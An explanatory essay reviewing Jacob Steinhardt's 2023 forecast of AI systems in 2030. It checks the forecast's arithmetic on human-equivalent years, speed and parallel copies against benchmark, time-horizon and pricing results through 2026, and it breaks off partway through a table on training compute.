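# Jacob Steinhardt's "What will GPT-2030 look like?": the forecast, its arithmetic and its record so far

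## The 2023 forecast and how it was made

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text. They read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In training, a developer runs the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. In inference, the trained model does work for users. One run of the model's computation is called a forward pass, and it produces one token when the model is writing. Engineers measure the computation in both phases by counting FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations.

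In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, whose skill at programming and letter-writing surprised many people. On 7 June Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher and professor at Berkeley, published *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), a forecast of what such models would be like in 2030. It describes a hypothetical system, GPT2030, whose skills, computing resources and speed he projected from past trends.

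### The misses behind it

Steinhardt had been tracking surprises in AI progress for two years. In August 2021 his research group asked forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of hard high-school competition problems that the group had released. At least one person had told the group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were far too hard for current models. The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of the problems, and the forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022. On the day the question closed, Google reported that Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and technical text, had scored 50.3%.

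The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level, where they expected 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%. Both results lay outside their 90% intervals. They were closer on video recognition, and they slightly overestimated progress on robustness to deliberately altered images.

Steinhardt had been further off than the crowd. The crowd's 2025 forecast for MATH, 52%, had seemed startlingly high to him in 2021, and he was unsure whether even the top of his own range would have included 50%. He had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and Minerva's 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of what that group expected for 2026, so small prizes do not explain the miss. He gave a workshop talk about the episode, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*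 (2022). The blog Planned Obsolescence later concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt thought people underestimate progress in fast-moving fields because they look at the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. He called this a zeroth-order forecast. A first-order forecast measures the recent rate of improvement, extends it, and then adjusts for reasons to expect a slowdown or a speed-up. The names are like those in calculus, where a zeroth-order approximation uses only a function's current value and a first-order one also uses its slope.

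Steinhardt's own forecast for the MATH benchmark shows how much judgment the adjustment takes. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), written in July 2022 just after Minerva's release, describes a one-hour exercise with his students and colleagues. Scores had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022, which he calculated as 2.9 points a month. Twelve more months at that rate would give 85.1%. (The two dates are nearly sixteen months apart, so the rate was closer to 2.7 points a month, which would give about 83%.) Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a huge early gain, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of the old pace, reaching 71%.

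Steinhardt also made a second estimate, based on improvements within easy reach. Minerva chose its answers by majority vote among many attempts, and it often produced a correct solution that was outvoted. Around 30% of its remaining errors were calculation mistakes. He added up the gains from fixing such problems and got a median of 21 points, which again brought the forecast to 71%. He then raised his median to 73% to move closer to the crowd forecast of 74% on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

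A year later the best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. On MMLU he had forecast 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself and Metaculus roughly level at the top, followed by the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters (generalists with strong track records), and Hypermind last. He acknowledged that two questions are a thin record. The trend line alone would have overshot the MATH result by about 15 points, so his guess that progress would slow mattered as much as the slope.

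Forecasters could also learn something from a careful look at existing models. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record in 2022 at 67.5%, but Minerva was far better at the science and mathematics questions, which made up a third of the total. A model with both strengths would have scored 74.2%, more than Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% for the following year. Steinhardt acknowledged in a footnote to the 2023 post that zeroth-order forecasting "already helps a lot if done right". He thought many people astonished by ChatGPT would already have been impressed by OpenAI's earlier models, which had a clumsier interface.

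First-order forecasting also requires a past rate of progress, and in August 2021 MATH was a few months old, with hardly any history. At best, a forecaster could have used a rate from elsewhere. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper.

Some readers of the 2023 post rejected the extrapolation. In several experiments, transformers, the network design behind the GPT models, had learned shortcuts instead of general procedures, and these critics did not see how more data or computing power would fix that. This is a good objection to a forecast based on model size alone, but a benchmark trend also reflects many improvements in method. Majority voting alone raised Minerva's MATH score by almost 17 points, and prompting the model to reason step by step also helped. Extending the trend assumes that researchers will keep finding such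 improvements, whether or not they keep using transformers.

### The inputs and the headline numbers

For GPT2030, Steinhardt had to extend the method to a seven-year forecast and to quantities that no contest had scored. He used scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. He took a projection of future training runs from Besiroglu and colleagues, who had fitted it to more than 500 past models, and an estimate of when high-quality text would run out from Villalobos and colleagues.

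Steinhardt based his forecast of future skills on the recent pace of improvement on benchmarks and on Metaculus, whose forecasters then expected a score of 92% on MATH by 2025. The best score was 94.8% when Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) closed on 1 January 2025. For speed, Steinhardt used measurements that his collaborator Lev McKinney made in April 2023 by timing models as they counted upward from 1. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, and the smaller GPT-3.5 produced 1,641.

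| Property of GPT2030 | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one copy | 5 times human thinking speed | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Work that its training compute would pay for | 1.8 million human-equivalent years | 0.4 to 10 million |
| Learning pooled across copies | 2,500 human-equivalent years a day | none given |
| Skills | Superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics | none given |
| Kinds of data | Text and images, possibly also molecular structures, network traffic, brain scans and others | none given |

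The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Steinhardt's probability distribution, so even a well-calibrated forecaster should expect the true value to fall outside such a range half the time. The range for speed includes a model that thinks half as fast as a human. Steinhardt added that the ranges were probably too narrow, because he had worked out only the mainline case and made no allowance for "other" possibilities. Examples include a war over chip factories or a new kind of neural network.

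### The human-equivalent year

To express a model's output in years of human work, Steinhardt needed an exchange rate between text and thought. He collected several. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300 and can follow speech at about 400. For thinking he used a study that he cites as Korba (2016), which puts the rate of inner speech at 380 words a minute. Since most of the figures fell between 300 and 400, he settled on 380. At 4 tokens to 3 words that makes 507 tokens a minute, which he rounded to 500. Over a year without sleep or weekends:

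500 tokens × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 365.25 days ≈ 263 million tokens

Every count of "years" in the forecast uses this unit, which is uncertain for several reasons. The figure of 380 words a minute counts the condensed fragments in which people think. Korba estimates that the same thought, written out in full sentences, would come to about 4,200 words a minute, eleven times as many. A direct timing of full sentences suggests a lower rate. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, had 20 adults produce sentences silently and aloud, and the silent ones were only slightly faster. Both findings can be true if Korba's larger figure counts the words needed to write a thought down and Netsell's experiment measures how fast people recite sentences inwardly. In that case, "words per minute of thought" has at least two meanings.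 The measure may not apply to some people at all, since Nedergaard and Lupyan report that adults' experience of inner speech ranges from near constant to nonexistent.

Steinhardt also thought a token-to-word ratio of 3:2 or even 2:1 would be more realistic than the one he used. Others have assumed quite different rates, such as the 100 tokens a minute in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that forecasts an explosion of automated AI research. Steinhardt's years also count every hour of the year, so each equals about 4.4 working years of 2,000 hours.

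The table below keeps the model's output fixed and changes only the human yardstick.

| Yardstick | Tokens per human minute | "1.8 million years" becomes | "5 times human speed" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's choice | 500 | 1.8 million | 5 times |
| The same, at 2 tokens a word | 760 | 1.2 million | 3.3 times |
| Speaking rate, 160 words a minute | 213 | 4.2 million | 12 times |
| Aschenbrenner's rate | 100 | 9 million | 25 times |
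| Extended thought, 4,200 words a minute | 5,600 | 160,000 | 0.45 times |
| Steinhardt's rate, 2,000-hour year | 500 | 7.9 million | 5 times |

The extended figure for human thinking speed is 56 times Aschenbrenner's, a wider gap than the 25-fold range Steinhardt gave for the amount of work. GPT2030 would think at less than half the speed of a person using the extended figure, and 25 times as fast using Aschenbrenner's.

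Which figure gives the fairer comparison depends on the task. When a model reasons through a problem, it writes mostly in complete sentences, so the extended figure is the closer match for a person's abbreviated thoughts. Steinhardt granted that models were wordy and that each of their words accomplished less than one of ours. He thought further training could remove much of the padding, though perhaps not enough to make their reasoning as brief as elliptic thought. When a model writes code or a referenced argument, it is producing finished work, which no person does at 380 words a minute, so that unit understates the model's speed relative to a person's.

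Some of the forecast does not depend on how tokens are converted into human years. The 1.8 million years stand for about 470 trillion tokens, whatever one believes about inner speech. By the same method, the computing power that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have been enough for 3,400 years, so the projected growth is roughly 530-fold in any unit. Claims about growth are therefore more reliable than claims about how many people the model would replace.

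### Extrapolation since 2023

Later forecasts give a broader test of the advice to trust measured rates over intuition. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

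In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and models passed 50% a year earlier than that. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the total was $100 billion by July. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026.

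Todd, though, had been extrapolating, and his forecasts were still too low. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between that pace and the older one, but the faster pace continued. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when on a steady logarithmic curve it is equal to one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and his forecasts improved. A first-order forecast can therefore fail because it extrapolates from the wrong period or on the wrong scale. Steinhardt's points-per-month calculation for MATH worked because scores were already in the middle of the scale, but it would have misled him if he had started from 6.9%.

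Some crowds made accurate short-term forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. But the same respondents underestimated results by about 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and by 12.6 points on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use.

Overestimates are harder to find. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be too high. Events have also moved at only 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid takeoff. But that scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

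## Skills and independence: the forecast against results to 2026

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at coding and mathematics, and he supported this with benchmark forecasts for particular years. AI systems passed both mathematical thresholds earlier than he forecast. The coding threshold is harder to date because the benchmark fell out of common use.

### Coding

By 2023 GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on problems posted after its training data ended on LeetCode, a site of interview-style programming problems. DeepMind's AlphaCode was level with the median competitor on Codeforces, a harder contest site. Steinhardt considered the APPS benchmark harder still. Parsel, a method in which a language model splits a program into small functions, had raised the APPS score from AlphaCode's 7.8% to 25.5%. The median Metaculus forecast was that the score would reach 80% in 2027,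 which Steinhardt thought would exceed all but the very best humans.

Leading developers now rarely report APPS scores, so there is no clear date for that threshold. Newer tests give better evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software and research tasks and gives models the same tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models usually match or beat those people at coding and optimization. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used more than 20 billion tokens on practical jobs, and placed it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

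### Mathematics

Steinhardt expected models to improve further at mathematics through fewer arithmetic mistakes, better step-by-step reasoning, better data, and autoformalization, which turns ordinary mathematical text into statements a computer can check. Metaculus forecasters expected a score of 92% on MATH by 2025 and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for high-school students, in 2028.

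OpenAI's o1 model passed the MATH threshold in September 2024. In July 2025, three years ahead of the forecast, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. A year later Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).

Research mathematics followed quickly. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, came in November 2026.

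Steinhardt's own, more modest forecast was that GPT2030 would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. In a footnote, he proposed testing this by giving GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego five theorem statements picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50% chance that GPT2030 would solve a larger share than the median professor and take less than the median time on those it solved.

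No one appears to have run this test. It would need a time limit, which the footnote doesn't specify, and theorems newer than the model's training data, since otherwise the model might recall the published proofs. The test may be easier than it sounds, because most mathematicians do not work in combinatorics and the median professor might prove only one of the five theorems, or none. If a model has the same independent chance of proving each theorem, it needs a 13% chance on each to have even odds of proving at least one, and about 31% to have even odds of proving at least two.

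Existing results do not measure that success rate directly. FrontierMath tests final answers, olympiad problems are meant to take hours at most, and famous proofs are successes selected from an unknown number of attempts. Still, 31% seems a low requirement for systems with this record, and they work quickly, so Steinhardt's 50% now seems too low.

### Unfamiliar data and physical work

Steinhardt also expected developers to train models on data that people rarely handle, such as protein structures, network traffic and astronomical images. He reasoned that customers would pay for a model that could explain and edit proteins or engineering designs, and that developers running out of text would look for other large datasets. The resulting model might understand stars and genes much better than people do, and might design novel proteins while struggling with basic physical tasks.

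General-purpose models can now design proteins, a task usually left to specialized biology models. OpenAI described models doing so through reasoning and code in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026). Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), and specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. This is the kind of surprise Steinhardt had in mind, but the models may have learned much of what they know about protein design from biologists' writing, without gaining the intuitive grasp of raw biological data that he imagined. Leading developers disclose little about their training data, so the forecasts for network traffic and astronomical images are hard to check.

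He expected physical skills to come more slowly. Collecting data with robots is much more expensive than with software, and evolution has made people good at handling objects, so the human standard is high. He gave a 40% chance that by 2030 a general-purpose model would be able to assemble a scale-replica Ferrari on its own, as defined by a Metaculus question.

That forecast has not been resolved. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet could handle real-world coffee-making tasks of only about two minutes, when the best models could do software tasks that take a person about five hours. Visual computer use also lagged far behind software, partly because the models perceived screens poorly. It has since improved, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes a task. But using a computer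 is very different from fitting small parts together, so 40% still seems a reasonable estimate.

### The objection about shortcuts

The objection that transformers learn shortcuts came from an AI researcher who posts as xuan. In June 2023 xuan called it highly implausible that scaling would keep bringing such gains. The objection applied to the forecast of superhuman skill, but not to those of faster models, parallel copies or training on several kinds of data. According to xuan, a large enough network can fit any dataset with special-case rules that give the same answers as a general algorithm. More data would then lead the network to add more special cases, and it would still fail on problems unlike those in its training.

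Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested this directly in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), one of the papers xuan cited. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, such as reversing a string. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the memory a machine needs to solve them. The simplest need only a fixed number of internal states. Harder ones need a stack, where the machine can reach only the top item, or a tape that it can read and write anywhere. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 40 symbols and then tested on inputs of 41 to 500. A network that had learned the right algorithm should do almost as well on the longer inputs.

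| Task | Memory needed | Accuracy by guessing | Transformer | Network with a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a count is odd or even | Fixed states | 50% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | Stack | 50% | 62.3% | 100% |
| Add binary numbers | Tape | 50% | 54.3% | 100% |
| Multiply binary numbers | Tape | 50% | 52.2% | 58.5% |
| Sort symbols | Tape | 20% | 91.9% | 70.7% |

Transformers reached the 90% threshold for success on two of the 15 tasks, while networks with a tape reached it on 11. Extra training data did not close the gap. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the signals that encode each symbol's position, because on long inputs these take values that did not occur in training. They could not rule out that some setting of the weights would solve the tasks, but their training had not found one.

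Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on solutions with every step written out gave the same pattern. Many of its partly correct answers came from surface regularities. For instance, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get it right without multiplying the full numbers.

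Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors compound over long chains of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices a mistake, will finish a 100-step problem correctly 37% of the time.

One reply to xuan was that these results ignored how people use transformers in practice. Even simple scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model keep notes, call tools or try again, lets a transformer carry out more kinds of computation. Worked solutions did not fix GPT-3's failures, which shows that writing out the steps is not enough by itself. Another reply was that a language model need not be a transformer, and that seven years is a decent amount of time to find something better. xuan agreed, but thought a forecaster who relies on new algorithms should say so. Steinhardt had only partly done this. His list of likely improvements in mathematics was mostly about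 methods, but he projected computing power from scaling trends.

At least for mathematics and for coding with a clear test of success, xuan was wrong about whether the skills would arrive. It is hard to see how a stock of special cases from old problems could yield proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. The experiments are still valid, but they tell us less about what a model can do in practice, because a model that can write and run a program does not need to multiply long numbers using its weights alone.

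Scaling alone probably did not produce the skills. After 2023, developers relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped", which in the research literature usually means that data passes through the same layers more than once. If it means that here, OpenAI also changed the architecture, which would allow more steps of computation for each token.

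Computing power still mattered, since reinforcement learning uses a great deal of it, but its contribution is hard to isolate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, along with far more reinforcement learning, had made progress somewhat faster than before without any very large jumps. Measuring the effect of computing power alone would require training a model with 2023 methods and 2026 computing power, and no one appears to have published such an experiment.

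### How long a model can work alone

Steinhardt thought that in many kinds of research, a lack of independence would limit GPT2030 more than a lack of skill. In 2023 models could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck and the quality fell. His "very rough" guess was that GPT2030 would run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. At 500 tokens a minute, one such day is 720,000 tokens, so he was forecasting runs several hundred times longer than those of 2023.

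He added that if the model worked at five times human speed, people would need to check on it every several hours. At that speed, the model would do three eight-hour days of work in 4.8 hours and three 24-hour days of work in 14.4 hours, so his interval fits working days better than the round-the-clock days in the rest of his forecast.

A commenter on the post doubted that progress would pause at tasks lasting days. The commenter argued that a model able to work reliably for a day on many different tasks would already have learned general skills for staying on course, and would soon manage weeks, months and years. Another reader replied that the limit comes from managers changing what they want. An employee could keep working for months, but after a few days would have an outdated idea of the manager's wishes. On this view, a more capable model would still need frequent check-ins.

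METR's time horizon is the closest measurement available. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes 50% of the time. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against human time to find where it crosses 50%. Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

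That figure of 27 hours measures the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses this misreading in its list of common questions. A model might finish a 27-hour task in one hour, or run for a week on a series of easy tasks.

The 50% success rate also matters, because anyone deciding how long to leave a model to work alone would probably want a higher one. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, a 27-hour horizon at 50% shrinks to about 9 hours at 80% and to 23 minutes at 99%.

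If 27 hours is a measure of difficulty, it equals 3.4 eight-hour working days, which would already match Steinhardt's guess for 2030. Counted around the clock, it is only slightly more than one day. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler, found that plausible errors in the human task times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10%.

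The trend partly supports the commenter. Horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and a doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. If the pace holds, horizons will reach a working month in about ten months and a 2,000-hour working year in a little under two years.

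But measured horizons do not yet show the sudden takeoff in reliability that the commenter described. If success beyond some task length depended mainly on general skills for staying on course, even longer tasks would be no harder for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined how difficulty rises with human time across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty could still level off among tasks that take days, where there is less data.

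METR's tasks cannot test the argument about changing wishes, because their instructions stay fixed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's results with internal data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' tasks, which are less tidy. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the internal horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes. By that standard, models are still far from the several days Steinhardt forecast.

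### An uneven worker

Steinhardt warned against imagining GPT2030 as a sped-up human. He expected it to fail at some tasks people find easy and to master some they find hard, because people and models learn from very different material.

Tests on office work support him. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the two leading models averaged 65%. By the November round, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in that round met the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

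The weaknesses were mostly in judgment. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them review themselves. METR saw similar weaknesses when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. But METR called the best attempt "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, whereas a year earlier every model had fallen clearly below it.

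Models also differ in ways that an average score doesn't show. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's overall benchmark index but scored 17 points lower on the office tasks.

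## Speed and number of copies: the derivations and their errors

Steinhardt derived GPT2030's speed and number of copies from hardware data and scaling laws. A reader can check most of the steps with a calculator, and some give different results from the ones he wrote.

### How fast one copy runs

In McKinney's counting tests, GPT-4 wrote at about the speed that Steinhardt assigned to human thought, and GPT-3.5 was about three times as fast. McKinney stopped the models at different lengths, from 100 to 1,900 tokens, and fitted a line through the times to separate the delay before a reply begins from the time each further token takes. McKinney also timed a family of open models on a single A100 GPU, an AI chip from 2020. The smallest, with 70 million weights, produced 31,809 tokens a minute, and the largest, with 12 billion, produced 1,801. Across the family, a model ten times larger ran at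 about a quarter of the speed.

If models kept growing, they would tend to slow down. Extra layers slow them especially, because layers must run in sequence, whereas engineers can divide a wider layer among several chips. But chips and software were improving, and developers had a commercial reason to make models write faster than people read. After more than ten hours with the data, Steinhardt was still very uncertain whether models would get faster or slower. He chose five times human speed as his median because he thought going faster would bring little practical benefit.

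Steinhardt's median forecast of five times the human rate of 500 tokens a minute is about 42 tokens a second. His range of 0.5 to 20 times the human rate is about 4 to 167 tokens a second. OpenAI passed the median within months, at least briefly. A commenter pointed to speeds tracked by Fabien Roger, which show a November 2023 version of GPT-4 producing about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after release, six times the human rate. It later slowed to about 1,200 tokens a minute, perhaps because more people were using it.

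Leading models now run slightly faster than the forecast's median for 2030. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis put that model's speed at 62.2 tokens a second. The tester gives 54 for GPT-6 Astra, though another of its comparisons has about 45. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed |
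|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5, April 2023 | 27 | 3.3 |
| GPT2030, median forecast | 42 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 54 | 5.4 to 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 7.5 |
| GPT2030, sped up at the expense of copies | 1,040 | 125 |

### Trading copies for speed

The last row comes from a trade-off that Steinhardt worked out in a 2022 post on how quickly a transformer can complete one forward pass.

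A forward pass mostly multiplies the input by a series of large weight matrices. In Steinhardt's example, an A100 needs 330 microseconds to read 16 matrices from memory but only 1.6 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one input, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip processes 256 inputs together, it still reads each weight only once, and the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading. Developers therefore serve users in batches, which makes each token much cheaper.

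To go faster, engineers can cut each matrix into smaller square blocks and give each block its own chip. Suppose they make the sides of the blocks k times shorter and the batch k times smaller. Each chip then has k² times less data to move and k³ times less arithmetic to do. Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the pass finishes k² times sooner, and the arithmetic units are busy for only 1/k of the time. Since k² times as many chips now serve a batch k times smaller, the same hardware runs k³ times fewer copies. Throughput, the number of tokens all the copies together produce per unit of time, falls by a factor of k.

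With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies. A model that ran at 5 times human speed would now run at 125 times human speed, but the chips would do a fifth as much work in total.

Steinhardt misapplied this to GPT2030. He started with 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed and wrote that the owner could instead run a fifth as many at 125 times human speed, so that 360,000 agents could each do a year's work in three days. But the change would cut throughput to a fifth and the number of copies to 1/125, leaving 14,400 agents. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI takeoff, found the error, and a reader passed it on in the comments, adding that the higher figure would mean getting computing power for free. At that speed, 360,000 agents would do 45 million years of work a year, compared with 9 million for the 1.8 million slower copies they replaced.

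### Why leading models don't run at 125 times human speed

If quadrupling the speed only doubles the cost, it is odd that companies don't sell much faster models. In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI (2025) attributes this to latency, the delay whenever chips exchange results, however little data they send. Chips that share a matrix have to combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start. Steinhardt knew that latency would eventually end the gains, but he put it at only about 1.5 microseconds. Erdil took timings from the chipmaker Nvidia's software and got a base delay of 6.8 microseconds, which grows as more chips take part.

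Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, and Erdil counts four exchanges in each, or 320 per pass. The delays from these exchanges total 2.2 milliseconds per pass, not counting the time the chips take to read the weights. At one token per pass, the model could not exceed about 460 tokens a second even if everything else were instantaneous, but 125 times human speed requires 1,040.

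Adding chips past a certain point makes a model slower. In a simplified version of Erdil's calculation, GPT-3 runs fastest on 42 H100s, Nvidia's 2022 chip, and reaches 148 tokens a second, or 18 times human speed. Steinhardt had pictured spreading it over 576 A100s.

Erdil also estimated the speed that gives customers the best value, assuming they will pay much more for faster tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this was 61 tokens a second, and the highest speed at any price was 122. For DeepSeek-V3 the two figures were 116 and 215. Both calculations include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. So providers could roughly double their speed, whereas Steinhardt thought a hundredfold gain was probably possible in theory. Each new chip generation Erdil compared increased speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token.

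The "fast modes" that AI companies sell offer a commercial check. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the option runs the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in capability. When the option launched in February, Claude Opus 4.6 ran 2.5 times faster for six times the price (Willison, 2026). Anthropic cut the fast price by two thirds for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the standard price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also lists up to 2.5 times the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, at $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of $20 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

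Under Steinhardt's rule, running 2.5 times faster means k = 1.58, so the cost should rise by 58%. A doubled price is close to that after allowing for a profit margin. But Anthropic's price multiple for the same speed-up fell from six to two within a year, so prices are a poor guide to costs. The size of the speed-up is more informative. Both companies stop at about 2.5 times, close to the headroom Erdil calculated.

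Some models do run at about a thousand tokens a second or faster. AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at 965, or 116 times human speed, and Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 on custom chips from Taalas. Spark is a smaller relative of OpenAI's main coding model and runs on wafer-sized chips made by Cerebras. An owner can probably reach 125 times human speed by using a smaller model or specialized chips, but not by spreading a leading model over more ordinary GPUs.

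### The training overhang

Steinhardt estimated the number of copies from the compute needed for training. Training a large model takes many chips, which can then run copies of the model. He called the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run the model the "training overhang".

For each token of training data, a model does a forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much compute. Training therefore takes as much compute as three forward passes per token, so the overhang grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Under Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 finding from DeepMind, the amount of data and the size of the model should each grow as the square root of training compute to make the best use of it.

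Steinhardt estimated compute in 2030 by taking the geometric mean of two forecasts, 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs (the central projection from Besiroglu and colleagues) and 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs (Metaculus). The result is about 10²⁸ FLOPs, which is 33,000 times what GPT-3 used.

| Step | Calculation | Human-equivalent years |
|---|---|---|
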